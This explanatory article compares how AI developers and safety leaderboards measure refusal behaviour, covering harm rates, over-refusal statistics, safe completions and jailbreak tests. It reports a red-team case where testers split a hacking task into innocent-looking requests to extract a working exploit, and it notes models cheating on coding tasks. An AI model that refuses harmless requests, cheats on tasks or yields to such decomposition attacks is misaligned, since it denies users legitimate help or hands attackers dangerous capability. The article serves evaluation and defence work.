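# What AI developers and safety leaderboards should report when comparing refusal behavior

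## What do published refusal figures measure?

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse some requests, including those for help with building a weapon or committing fraud. Developers publish figures on how their models handle harmful requests, and outside organisations publish rankings built on similar tests. People choosing a model read both as evidence of how safe it is.

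The simplest refusal is a single sentence such as "I can't help with that", but others are harder to recognise. A model may silently replace the request with a milder one and answer that, or say it will not help and then help anyway. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, therefore classify each answer by whether it delivers all of the requested task, a recognisable part of it, or none, regardless of what the model says it will do. They sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 recent models. The models carried out the full task 17% of the time and part of it 4% of the time. In 2% of cases no answer came back, apparently because a safety filter had blocked the request.

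Such blocks make the word "refusal" even more ambiguous. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates three points at which a request can fail: a classifier that screens the request, the model's own written refusal, and a filter that screens the finished answer. On one set of harmless but risky-sounding prompts, the classifier in front of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 stopped 17.4% of requests, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. A published refusal rate of 23.6% would be correct, but the classifier would account for about three quarters of it.

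### How a test runs

The tester assembles a set of prompts and sends each one to the model under chosen evaluation settings. A grader labels each answer, and the tester divides the number of answers with a given label by the number of prompts.

Prompt sets vary widely in size and source. Some researchers write a few hundred questions by hand. OpenAI took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from anonymised ChatGPT traffic for a 2025 study. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses 100,000 prompts sampled from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, to estimate how often the language model Beam refuses in ordinary use. The test settings include the version of the model, the system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's first message), whether filters outside the model are running, and whether the conversation lasts one turn or several.

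The grader may be a person, a rule that searches for phrases such as "I cannot", or another language model. The reported refusal rate depends as much on the grader's list of labels as on its accuracy. The Beam developers' grader sorts responses into refusals, pivots, clarifications and answers. Beam refused 2.3% of the WildChat prompts and pivoted on another 1.1%, so a tester who counts pivots as refusals would report 3.4% for the same responses.

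### Two kinds of error

A test request is either harmful or harmless, and the model either refuses it or answers it. That gives four outcomes.

| | The model refuses | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Intended result | Error if the answer is unsafe; raises the harm rate |
| **Harmless request** | Error; raises the benign refusal rate | Intended result |

Each error has its own rate, and lower is better for both:

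harm rate = harmful requests that received an unsafe answer ÷ all harmful requests in the test

benign refusal rate = harmless requests that the model refused ÷ all harmless requests in the test

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) expresses the same quantities as conditional probabilities. The harmful compliance rate is P(unsafe answer | toxic prompt), and the over-refusal rate is P(refusal | benign prompt). Other researchers call over-refusal "false refusal" or "exaggerated safety."

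A model that refuses every request has a harm rate of zero, the best possible score, because it never gives an unsafe answer. It is also useless, but only its benign refusal rate, which would be 100%, shows that.

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* acknowledges that "a model can be safe if it refuses everything". At the other extreme, a model that answers every request, including how to poison a neighbour, has a benign refusal rate of zero.

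### XSTest

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests both whether a model refuses harmless questions and whether it answers dangerous ones. It has 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous and 200 dangerous questions made by changing the harmless ones as little as possible. For example, one harmless question is about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program, and its dangerous counterpart is about killing a person. The harmless questions come in ten types of 25, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence inside video games, historical events, and private details of fictional characters.

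The researchers ran three models of the time, two of them with and without a system prompt that stressed safety, and labelled the answers by hand. These are the shares that each model refused outright:

| Model | Harmless questions refused | Harmful questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 23.5% |
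| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% |

Someone who saw only the right-hand column would pick the first Llama 2, a model that refused to explain how to kill an opponent in the video game *Call of Duty*. Merging the columns would be worse, because Mistral 7B with its safety prompt refused 199 of the 450 questions, one short of the 200 a perfect model would refuse, but 24 of those refusals were to harmless questions. Each rate therefore needs its own denominator. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), for example, reports over-refusal on XSTest as a fraction of the 250 harmless questions alone.

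The table also leaves out partial refusals, such as an answer that condemns killing time at the airport and then suggests ways to do it. Llama 2 with its original prompt partially refused a further 21.6% of the harmless questions, so its benign refusal rate is 38% without partial refusals and 59.6% with them. The rate is 48.4% if a program looks for stock refusal phrases, and 36% if GPT-4 labels the answers and partial refusals count. Röttger and colleagues found that changing the grader changed the models' refusal rates but not their ranking. The phrase-matching program also mistook GPT-4's condolences to the owner of a dead hamster for a refusal because they began with "I'm sorry".

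XSTest consists of short English questions with no follow-up turns. The XSTest paper warns that failing the test shows a specific weakness, but passing it does not show a general strength. This warning matters more now than in 2023 because many models now do well on the test. The models in the *Door-in-the-Face* study consistently refused only 0.4 to 2.8% of its harmless questions, and AIMS's *XSTest*, a Stanford lab's page on the test, lists it as saturated, meaning that most models do so well that their scores barely differ.

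### Safe completions

The grid of four outcomes assumes that a model either refuses or answers. In August 2025 OpenAI published a training method that drops this assumption. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains why with two questions about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. Both ask for the same technical details, but one is worded more like a request from someone with bad intentions. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to refuse, answered the neutral version in full and flatly refused the other. It had learned to respond based on the apparent intent of the person asking, so anyone who phrased the request blandly enough could get the information.

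The new method judges the output instead. The model learns to answer directly when the request is harmless, to give general guidance without operational detail when the topic is restricted, and to refuse with an explanation and alternatives when no part of the request is safe to fulfil. In the later stage of training, OpenAI scores each response for safety and helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and multiplies the two scores. A seriously unsafe response scores 0 however useful it is, and a curt refusal scores low because it is unhelpful. GPT-5, the first model that OpenAI trained this way, declined to give electrical values for the pyrotechnics question. It pointed to professional fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of specifications to request from a supplier.

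OpenAI calls such responses safe completions. To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained one version of a smaller model to give safe completions and another to refuse, keeping the rest of the training the same. The safe-completion version was safer on requests with an ambiguous purpose and about as safe on openly malicious ones, apart from a small decline on malicious requests for help with illicit acts. Its safe answers to malicious requests also scored more than one point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's content policy judged 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. OpenAI supplied the prompts, the models and most of the grading, so these results are decent evidence that the method works at OpenAI but weaker evidence about other developers' models.

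Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 60, gives safe partial help on 30 and produces unsafe content for 10. Its refusal rate on harmful requests is 60%, its safe completion rate (the share of harmful requests it handles without unsafe content) is 90%, and its harm rate is 10%. When models could only refuse or comply, the refusal rate and the safe completion rate were equal. Now that models can also give safe partial help, a drop in refusals of harmful requests may mean that a model produces unsafe content more often, or only that it gives safe partial help where it used to refuse.

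The same response can be classified in opposite ways. The XSTest rules count an answer that offers only alternatives as a full refusal, while GPT-5's reply about the pyrotechnics is a safe completion by OpenAI's standard. Li and colleagues record safe help that the model actually provides as a separate feature. Their automated grader matched the human labels on that feature 83% of the time, compared with 95% on whether the model had complied.

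OpenAI's headline measures count any answer without unsafe content as a success, including a refusal. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses a metric called "not_unsafe" for both GPT-5 and the refusal-trained o3. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the safe completion rate as its primary metric, although its section on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) still reports refusal rates. A model that refuses everything would score 100% on any of these metrics.

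### Where the figures appear

The documents that report refusal figures descend from a proposal by a group of mostly Google researchers. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) observed that makers of electronic components publish datasheets showing performance under different test conditions, and that machine learning had nothing comparable. They suggested releasing each model with a one- or two-page model card covering its intended uses, the choice of metrics, the test data, the results and any caveats. Neither of their two examples was a chatbot; one model detected smiling faces and the other detected toxic comments.

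Two parts of the proposal are directly relevant to refusal figures. Mitchell and colleagues wanted results reported separately for different groups of people and different conditions, because an average can hide errors that fall mainly on one group. They also wrote for engineers, rival developers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, policymakers, and people affected by its decisions. They argued that if model cards became standard, these readers could make informed comparisons between models.

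Developers of large language models now often publish a system card, a long document that describes both the model and the safeguards around it. Anthropic (2026) condenses its system cards into summary tables. In a system card, the developer reports on its own product, so the natural comparison is with its earlier models.

Safety leaderboards compare companies by having one organisation run the same tests on models from many developers. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems to test them, has reports on 78 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The newest leaderboard is the Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December. It measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and its stated purpose is to help users and decision-makers choose a model.

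Developers, leaderboards and researchers disagree about what must accompany a harm rate before anyone can use it for such a choice. The four items in dispute are a benign refusal rate for the same model under the same conditions, the evaluation settings, the prompt set, and results by category. Settings can matter as much as the model does. Removing a system prompt cut Llama 2's outright refusals of harmless questions from 38% to 14%. The prompt set can also change the result. The models that refused at most 2.8% of XSTest's harmless questions in the *Door-in-the-Face* study refused between 15 and 45% of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder set. Rates can also vary widely between categories. GPT-4's overall rate on XSTest was 6.4%, but it refused 52% of the questions about fictional characters' private details and refused none outright in seven of the ten types.

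## What do developers report in their model cards and system cards?

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards of one or two pages, but OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra is about 28,000 words long, according to Free Systems' website *Model Cards*. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from the same month, has more than 200 pages. Its main results on refusals are in two small tables on pages 60 and 61.

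Free Systems covers 28 models from nine developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. OpenAI and Anthropic made 16 of the 28, and they report refusals differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has one table of results for harmful requests and another for harmless ones. OpenAI reports Astra's results on harmful requests in a table but its results on harmless ones in a chart.

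| | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful requests** | Share of responses that did not assist the harm, in a table | Safe completion rate, in a table |
| **Harmless requests** | Benign refusal rate, in a table | "Safety Pareto" chart, with no figure in the text |
| **Split by type of harm** | One overall rate for 16 policy areas, with separate figures for child safety; results by area for long conversations | Safe completion rates by category |
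| **Settings stated** | Final version of the model, thinking switched on, with and without a system prompt, production safeguards off | System-level safeguards off |
| **Prompts described** | Clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests in seven languages | Difficult conversations modelled on real use |
| **Models compared** | Claude models only | OpenAI models only |

### Anthropic's two rates

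Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released version 5.2 of both in November (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), but the 5.1 card is a good example of how the company pairs its figures.

Anthropic tested the model on single requests covering 16 areas of its Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude. Its "harmless response rate" is the same as the safe completion rate, the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely. The table below gives the corresponding harm rate. Anthropic ran each test both through the API, the interface that software developers use, with no system prompt, and on claude.ai, its consumer chat service, with a system prompt that includes safety instructions.

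| Model | Harm rate, API | Benign refusal rate, API | Harm rate, claude.ai | Benign refusal rate, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0% | 0.47% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.59% | 0.80% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 0.46% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.91% | 0.03% | Not offered | Not offered |

On the API, Fable 5.1 has the highest harm rate of the five models and the lowest benign refusal rate. Sonnet 5 has a slightly lower harm rate than Opus 5, but it refused more than six times as many harmless requests.

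In the claude.ai columns, Fable 5.1 is about as safe as Fable 5 and refuses fewer harmless requests, an improvement that the harm rate alone would not show. The two models differ by 0.01 percentage points on harmful requests, far less than the margin of error. The refusal rate on harmless requests fell from 0.59% to 0.34%, a gap larger than the two margins of error combined.

All four models that Anthropic tested in both settings had a lower harm rate and a higher benign refusal rate on claude.ai. The tradeoff looks good for Fable 5.1, whose harm rate fell by a factor of 11 while it refused about one harmless request in 300. Sonnet 5's benign refusal rate rose more than Fable 5.1's, and its harm rate fell less.

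### What the overall rate hides

Fable 5.1's harm rate on the API is 1.67 percentage points higher than Opus 5's. Anthropic attributes most of that gap to requests about illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. It does not report a rate for illegal substances. If each of the 16 policy areas supplied an equal share of the prompts, that rate would have to be at least 13 points higher than Opus 5's to account for more than half of the gap. The areas may not be equal in size, so the true difference could be smaller or larger.

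Not all of these answers are clearly failures. In one, Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for injection and then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Many of the flagged answers discouraged drug use, but Anthropic deliberately grades strictly and counted them as harmful because of the procedural detail. A public health worker might call the same answers harm reduction, and a developer with a more permissive policy could publish a lower harm rate for identical text.

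Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, again reports that the new model gave harmful answers slightly more often than Opus 5, mainly about illegal substances. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion). The summary describes its overall performance as "broadly comparable" to Opus 5's. That is fair as an average, but it would be little help to someone choosing a model for a service where stalking is the main worry.

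### Is the benign refusal rate really zero?

Fable 5.1 may still refuse some harmless requests, even though Anthropic reports a figure of 0%. All five Claude models scored below 0.6% on the API, so the test now barely separates them.

Opus 5 refuses harmless requests much more often when the prompts are harder. Anthropic reports that the model refused 0.09% of harmless requests on the API. On the harmless but risky-sounding prompts in the *Door-in-the-Face* study, it refused about 70 times as often, even without counting the requests that a classifier blocked. Both results can be correct, because Opus 5 rarely refuses the sensitive but acceptable questions in Anthropic's set but still commonly refuses harmless requests that are close to harmful ones.

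Anthropic's definition counts harmless prompts with which the model "declined to engage", so an answer that engages but leaves out the useful part, or buries it under warnings, may not count as a refusal. On XSTest, counting partial refusals like these raised Llama 2's benign refusal rate by more than 20 percentage points.

The rate also excludes blocks by the classifiers that protect the public version of Fable 5.1, because Anthropic ran these tests without its production safeguards. Anthropic reports a separate test of those blocks in the card's cybersecurity chapter. It sampled cybersecurity conversations from two older models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, and checked how many the newer models' safeguards would block. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's. Anthropic says it accepts some blocking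 of harmless work because Fable 5.1 is so capable at hacking.

Fable 5.1 is the least restrictive of the five models in the main table, but with the safeguards on, it is more restrictive than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 for defensive security work. The chart in the cybersecurity chapter is therefore more useful than the 0% in the main table to people who defend computer networks professionally.

### Longer conversations

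Anthropic tests how its models handle users who reveal a harmful purpose only gradually. Its policy experts describe an imaginary user's personality, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user over several turns. Anthropic reports the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout.

Testing with longer conversations finds weaknesses that single requests do not. On child safety, Fable 5.1 handled 99.90% of single harmful requests safely on the API, but it behaved appropriately in only 84% of the longer conversations. With the claude.ai system prompt, that figure rose to 100%. Anthropic reports how often the model refused single harmless requests about child safety, but not how often it refused in long harmless conversations. The 100% could therefore come from better judgement or from greater caution, and the published results don't show which.

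Anthropic warns against comparing scores between areas because each area has its own grading rules. The rules also change. Anthropic's new test of influence operations has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, and partial help towards a harmful outcome counts as harmful even if the model stops before finishing the task.

Anthropic's experts also read the transcripts, and their comments explain some of the scores. In one influence operation, the model helped with legitimate campaign messages but refused to write the posting schedule and account histories that would have made fake accounts look independent. In other conversations it helped before establishing what the user wanted, or relaxed a limit it had set earlier. It was also slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist when the user called the request an academic exercise. A developer fixing these problems would learn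 more from the comments than from the percentage, but the comments are harder to use for comparing companies because each company chooses which examples to describe.

### OpenAI's table and chart

OpenAI tests Astra on its Production Benchmarks, sets of conversations that resemble difficult cases from real use. It introduced them because recent models scored so well on its older tests that the results had become less informative. The main table gives a safe completion rate for each category of harm. OpenAI built the sets around cases that its existing models handled poorly and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

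OpenAI covers harmless requests in its Safety Pareto chart, which compares how safely Astra, GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 handle harmful requests with how helpful they are on legitimate ones. OpenAI reports that Astra is a Pareto improvement, meaning it got better on at least one measure without getting worse on the other.

This rules out the possibility that Astra became safer on these tests simply by refusing more, but "Pareto improvement" doesn't show how large the change was. If a model's harm rate stayed the same, a drop in its benign refusal rate from 10% to 5% would qualify, and so would a drop from 10% to 9.9%. Readers need the benign refusal rate itself to know how often Astra refuses harmless requests.

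The chart may also measure something broader than refusals. OpenAI describes the axis plotted against safety as helpfulness on legitimate requests, and says that Astra is less likely to refuse them or to add excessive or judgmental caveats. Counting caveats is sensible, since a lecture can be nearly as unhelpful as a refusal, but it means the result can't be compared directly with Anthropic's benign refusal rate.

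OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a one-page summary of the launch, repeats the claim of a Pareto improvement without figures. It also says that OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make it more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Astra will refuse more requests from those users, including some that have both harmful and legitimate uses, so a single benign refusal rate can't describe both flagged and unflagged users.

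### Refusal rates under attack

Both companies also report how their models respond to people trying to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, a large improvement over 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The set covers only requests that the model should refuse.

In a caution about such comparisons, the system card says that OpenAI expected earlier GPT models to do badly on its fixed set of jailbreaks, because it had attacking models write the prompts to defeat those earlier models. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data, to check that Astra had learned more than the tricks it saw in training.

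In a second test, the attacker can read Astra's answers and adapt. OpenAI gives the attacker up to *n* attempts, and Astra succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. This is much stricter than averaging the results. If a model had a 99% chance of resisting each attempt, and the attempts were independent, its chance of resisting 100 of them would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Real attempts are not independent, because the attacker learns from each answer, but the example shows how the same model could score 99% on one test and 37% on another.

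Anthropic hired outside companies to attack Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to get useful information on 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. It succeeded on two, both dual-use. Another company, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and described the model's refusals in cybersecurity as "consistently restrictive". This may be a drawback for security researchers with legitimate dual-use questions.

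A third company, Trajectory Labs, found a problem that refusal rates for individual requests would not show. Its testers split hacking tasks into small defensive or educational requests, each of which Anthropic's policy allows. Fable 5.1 blocked requests that stated the overall aim but answered the separate pieces. In four sessions, the testers got a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw) after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. A grader looking at Fable 5.1's answers one at a time could have marked nearly all of them correct.

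### Refusals by agents

A model that can run code or control a computer can do harm before it refuses in its final message. OpenAI therefore grades Astra's actions as well as its final message, and reports the results as safe completion rates in a separate table.

Anthropic reports both help and refusal rates for this test. As an agent, Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate of the models tested, and it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. Anthropic ran the test without its additional production safeguards. Either result alone would be misleading, because the first makes Opus 5.5 sound like the best model for security teams and the second makes it sound like the most dangerous. Together they suggest that the model is more willing to do all kinds of security work, and that Anthropic is relying more heavily on the safeguards around it to stop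 malicious work.

### Comparing one company's card with another's

Fable 5.1's safe completion rate of 94.67% is not directly comparable with one of Astra's because the two figures come from different tests. Anthropic's single-turn set contains clearly harmful requests, while OpenAI selected conversations that were difficult for its models. Each company also grades answers against its own policy, so a model could lose points on a rival's test for following its own developer's rules.

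Comparing scores across cards from the same company is risky too. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and prompts change, so readers should generally not compare scores from older cards with the latest ones. Anthropic notes that its figures for older models differ from those it first published because it routinely updates its tests. Both companies therefore rerun older models and print the new scores beside those of the latest model. A reader can compare Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 within one such table, but should not take Opus 5's score from its own launch card.

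Neither company includes competitors' models in its main tables on harmful requests. Anthropic includes figures for other developers' models elsewhere in its card. Most come from published results and public leaderboards, and some come from tests Anthropic ran itself.

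## What do safety leaderboards report?

Safety leaderboards run every model on the same tests, which removes the main obstacle to comparing Anthropic's figures with OpenAI's. Their organisers still have to choose which tests to use, how to turn the results into a ranking, and whether to lower a model's score for refusing harmless requests. Those choices can change the ranking even if no model's behaviour changes.

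### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis calculates its Safety Index from five evaluations. Four come from public tests: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The company wrote the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether common tricks can get round a model's refusals. It tested closed models through their developers' own services and ran open ones locally without safety filters.

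The index is a composite score. Artificial Analysis measures the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers, with both sets covering the same types of harm. It includes harmless requests because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first. It then takes a "refusal-weighted mean" of the two rates, which gives priority to refusals because the harms are so serious:

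score = w × share of harmful requests refused + (1 − w) × share of harmless requests answered

Here w is the weight on refusals, which must be above 50% for refusals to have priority. Two hypothetical models show how much the choice of w matters. Model A refuses 98% of harmful requests but answers only 70% of harmless ones. Model B refuses 90% and answers 95%.

| Weight on refusals | Model A | Model B | First place |
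|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 86.8 | 92.0 | B |
| 75% | 91.0 | 91.3 | B |
| 80% | 92.4 | 91.0 | A |

The order reverses when harmful requests get about 76% of the weight. At 80%, one extra point on harmful requests counts as much as four points on harmless ones. A company building a chatbot for teenagers might accept that tradeoff, but a toxicology lab probably wouldn't.

The launch article also plots the refusal rate on its own against each model's intelligence score. If the index is a single mean of the two overall rates, a reader who knows the weight can calculate the other rate. With a weight of 80%, a score of 92.4 and a refusal rate of 98% imply that the model answers 70% of harmless requests. But rounding the score to the nearest whole number could change that result by up to 2.5 points, so it is better to print the rate.

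Artificial Analysis starts its index with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Its industry partners said these harms concerned them most, and it hopes to set a baseline that others can build on. Its wider list of risks, drawn up with NVIDIA and Microsoft, also includes bias, manipulation and data privacy. The index leaves those out for now because the right response depends on judgement or context.

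This choice avoids some of the disputes that make system cards hard to compare, such as whether advice on safer injection is harmful. Few people would dispute that a request for a nerve agent is harmful. But a high score is little guide to how a model handles requests in the grey area, where models differ most in practice and buyers are most likely to need guidance.

The word "refused" may also cause a problem, because a grader who took it literally would mark down a safe completion that gave partial help. This should matter less for harms with no legitimate use, where a model can usually offer little safely, but it will matter more if the index expands to subtler harms as planned.

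### FORTRESS

One of the index's five evaluations uses Scale AI's *Fortress*, a test that also has its own leaderboard with a different ranking method. *Fortress* covers three areas: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activity. Experts wrote the harmful prompts and paired each one with a harmless prompt on a similar topic. For example, a request for a plan to repeat a crime might be paired with a request for a historical account of it.

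Each harmful prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the answer contains usable information. Three language models vote on each question, and the percentage of "yes" results is the answer's harm score. The model's risk score is the average harm score across all prompts. It is not quite the share of answers that were harmful, because a risk score of 20 could mean that a fifth of the answers scored 100 and the rest scored 0, or that every answer scored 20.

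Scale AI also reports an over-refusal score, the percentage of 500 harmless prompts that the model refused, but it ranks models by the risk score alone. These four older models show what that does:

| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking on | 24.76 | 1.89 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks above o3 because its risk score is three points lower, although it refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts. If Scale AI combined the two scores, the risk score would need more than about 82% of the weight for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to stay ahead. This 2024 model still ranks thirteenth on the current list, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 13.43 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 15.60. The margins of error overlap, so the three may be equally resistant to misuse, but readers would need to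 know how many harmless requests each model refuses before concluding that safety has not improved since 2024.

Scale AI's treatment of safety filters biases the scores further. If a developer's filter blocks a harmful prompt, the model gets a harm score of zero, the best possible result. If the filter blocks a harmless prompt, Scale AI does not count the block as a refusal. A developer could therefore improve its risk score with an imprecise filter, without any penalty for the harmless prompts it blocks. Under this rule, Claude Opus 5's refusal rate on harmless prompts in the *Door-in-the-Face* study would be 6.2% instead of 23.6%.

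### HELM Safety

Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, in *HELM Safety*, set out to make safety testing as standardised as capability testing. They cited a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which anyone had used on state-of-the-art models by March 2024. Their Stanford leaderboard began with 24 models and five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it contains | Harmless requests? |
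|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social bias | Tests bias, not refusal |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 plainly unsafe prompts | No |
| HarmBench | 321 unsafe prompts | No |
| Anthropic Red Team | 38,961 attacks from human testers | No |
| XSTest | 450 safe or unsafe prompts | Yes |

BBQ has correct answers, so HELM Safety scores it by accuracy. For the other four benchmarks, two language models grade each answer and the leaderboard averages their scores. Kaiyom and colleagues considered other graders but found that some refused to grade harmful text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet successfully graded only 73% of one model's HarmBench answers.

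The ranking score is the plain average of the five benchmark scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each benchmark counts for a fifth, whether it has 100 prompts or 58,000. XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, is the only one that penalises needless refusals, and 250 of its 450 questions are harmless. Harmless questions therefore account for one ninth of the total (1/5 × 250/450).

Suppose a model answers BBQ perfectly and refuses everything else. It would get full marks on the three tests of harmful requests and, if the graders gave no credit for refusing harmless questions, 0.44 on XSTest. Its average would be 0.89. Llama 2 with its original system prompt refused 38% of XSTest's harmless questions outright, which would lower its average by about 0.04. By comparison, the gap between the best and worst HarmBench scores that Kaiyom and colleagues list for nine models is 0.53, which makes a difference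 of 0.11 in the average.

Even 0.04 could matter near the top of the table. Stanford AIMS's pages *HarmBench*, *Anthropic Red Team* and *SimpleSafetyTests* each list their test as saturated across the 81 models now on the leaderboard. XSTest is also saturated. If two leading models are 0.01 apart, either a benign refusal rate nine points higher or a small change in how the graders mark borderline answers is enough to swap their ranks. The average can help a reader spot a model with serious weaknesses, but it is much less useful for choosing between first and fifth place.

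HELM Safety does better with the data behind the average. It publishes each model's response to every XSTest question, so anyone can separate the harmless questions from the harmful ones and calculate both error rates for every model. Few buyers will do this, but journalists and researchers can.

Kaiyom and colleagues warn that their results cannot show that a model is safe. When they added automatically generated attack text to the HarmBench prompts for nine models, scores fell by an average of 26%. Claude 3 Haiku dropped from second to fourth, and GPT-4o mini rose from fourth to second. A ranking based on direct requests may therefore poorly predict which model will resist a determined attacker.

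### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker focuses on that attacker. Gray Swan writes its own benchmarks, keeps the prompts private, and takes many of its attacks from public competitions that award prizes for breaking models. Two of its 17 benchmarks, those on chemical and biological misuse, are the closest to a conventional harm rate. Each measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets past the model's safeguards. Others test agents, for example by measuring how often a model cheats to finish an ordinary task.

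The tracker's front page has no overall score. It shows separate results for each model, and a reader can open a longer report. Here are three November models, with their FORTRESS risk scores for comparison:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating on tasks | FORTRESS risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% | 13.43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 16.00 |
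| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% | 14.24 |

Gray Swan's attackers broke through Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards about twice as often as GPT-6.2 Sol's, yet Neon has the better FORTRESS score. These results don't contradict each other, because the difference on FORTRESS is within the margin of error and FORTRESS also covers crime and terrorism. A claim that one model is safer should therefore include a description of the test.

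Reporting each test separately also makes sense when not every model has taken the same tests. Gray Swan has 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra but eight for Neon, and averages over such different sets of tests would be hard to interpret. The cheating figures measure something that no refusal test does, since a model can refuse every bomb-making question and still cheat on a coding task.

The front page shows misuse figures but not how often models refuse benign requests. A reader can infer that GPT-6.2 Astra is hard to misuse, but not whether it will answer a chemistry teacher's harmless questions.

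*Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports how models respond to 542 biology prompts that experts sorted by risk. It scores each model on the share of hazardous prompts it refuses and the share of benign or near-boundary prompts it answers. In early November, Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the hazardous prompts and answered 56.7% of the benign or near-boundary ones. Grok 4.7 refused about 80% and answered 97 to 99%. Opus 5.5 is clearly better on the first score, but a biology department also needs the second to see that the model would leave more than two in five acceptable questions of this kind unanswered.

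### AILuminate

AILuminate comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that also works on standards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes both AILuminate and HELM Safety among its safety benchmarks. AILuminate grades a system relative to a reference system, and this point of comparison makes the grade easier for a buyer to understand than an average of five differently scaled tests.

The disadvantage is that a system's grade also depends on the reference. If the reference gives unsafe answers to 4% of harmful requests and a new model does so for 2%, the new model has half the reference's harm rate. If the organisers then switched to a reference with a rate of 1%, the same model would have twice the reference's rate. A reader comparing grades from different years would need to know which reference each one used.

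A comparison of harm rates also doesn't measure how often models refuse harmless requests. A new model that refuses 40% of them could still earn a better grade than a reference that refuses 5%.

### One headline number or two rates?

One argument for a single number is that it helps buyers choose a model. The launch charts for the Artificial Analysis index draw on 56 models, and few people can compare 56 pairs of rates. A company that must pick one model will weigh safety against usefulness anyway, and a published formula at least lets other people see and criticise that weighing.

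Leaving out a composite score doesn't stop readers from ranking models by one number, because the table still has to be sorted by something. Scale AI publishes separate scores for risk and over-refusal but sorts its table by risk. The model ranked first on its older list refused a fifth of the harmless prompts. A composite score would have counted those refusals in the ranking.

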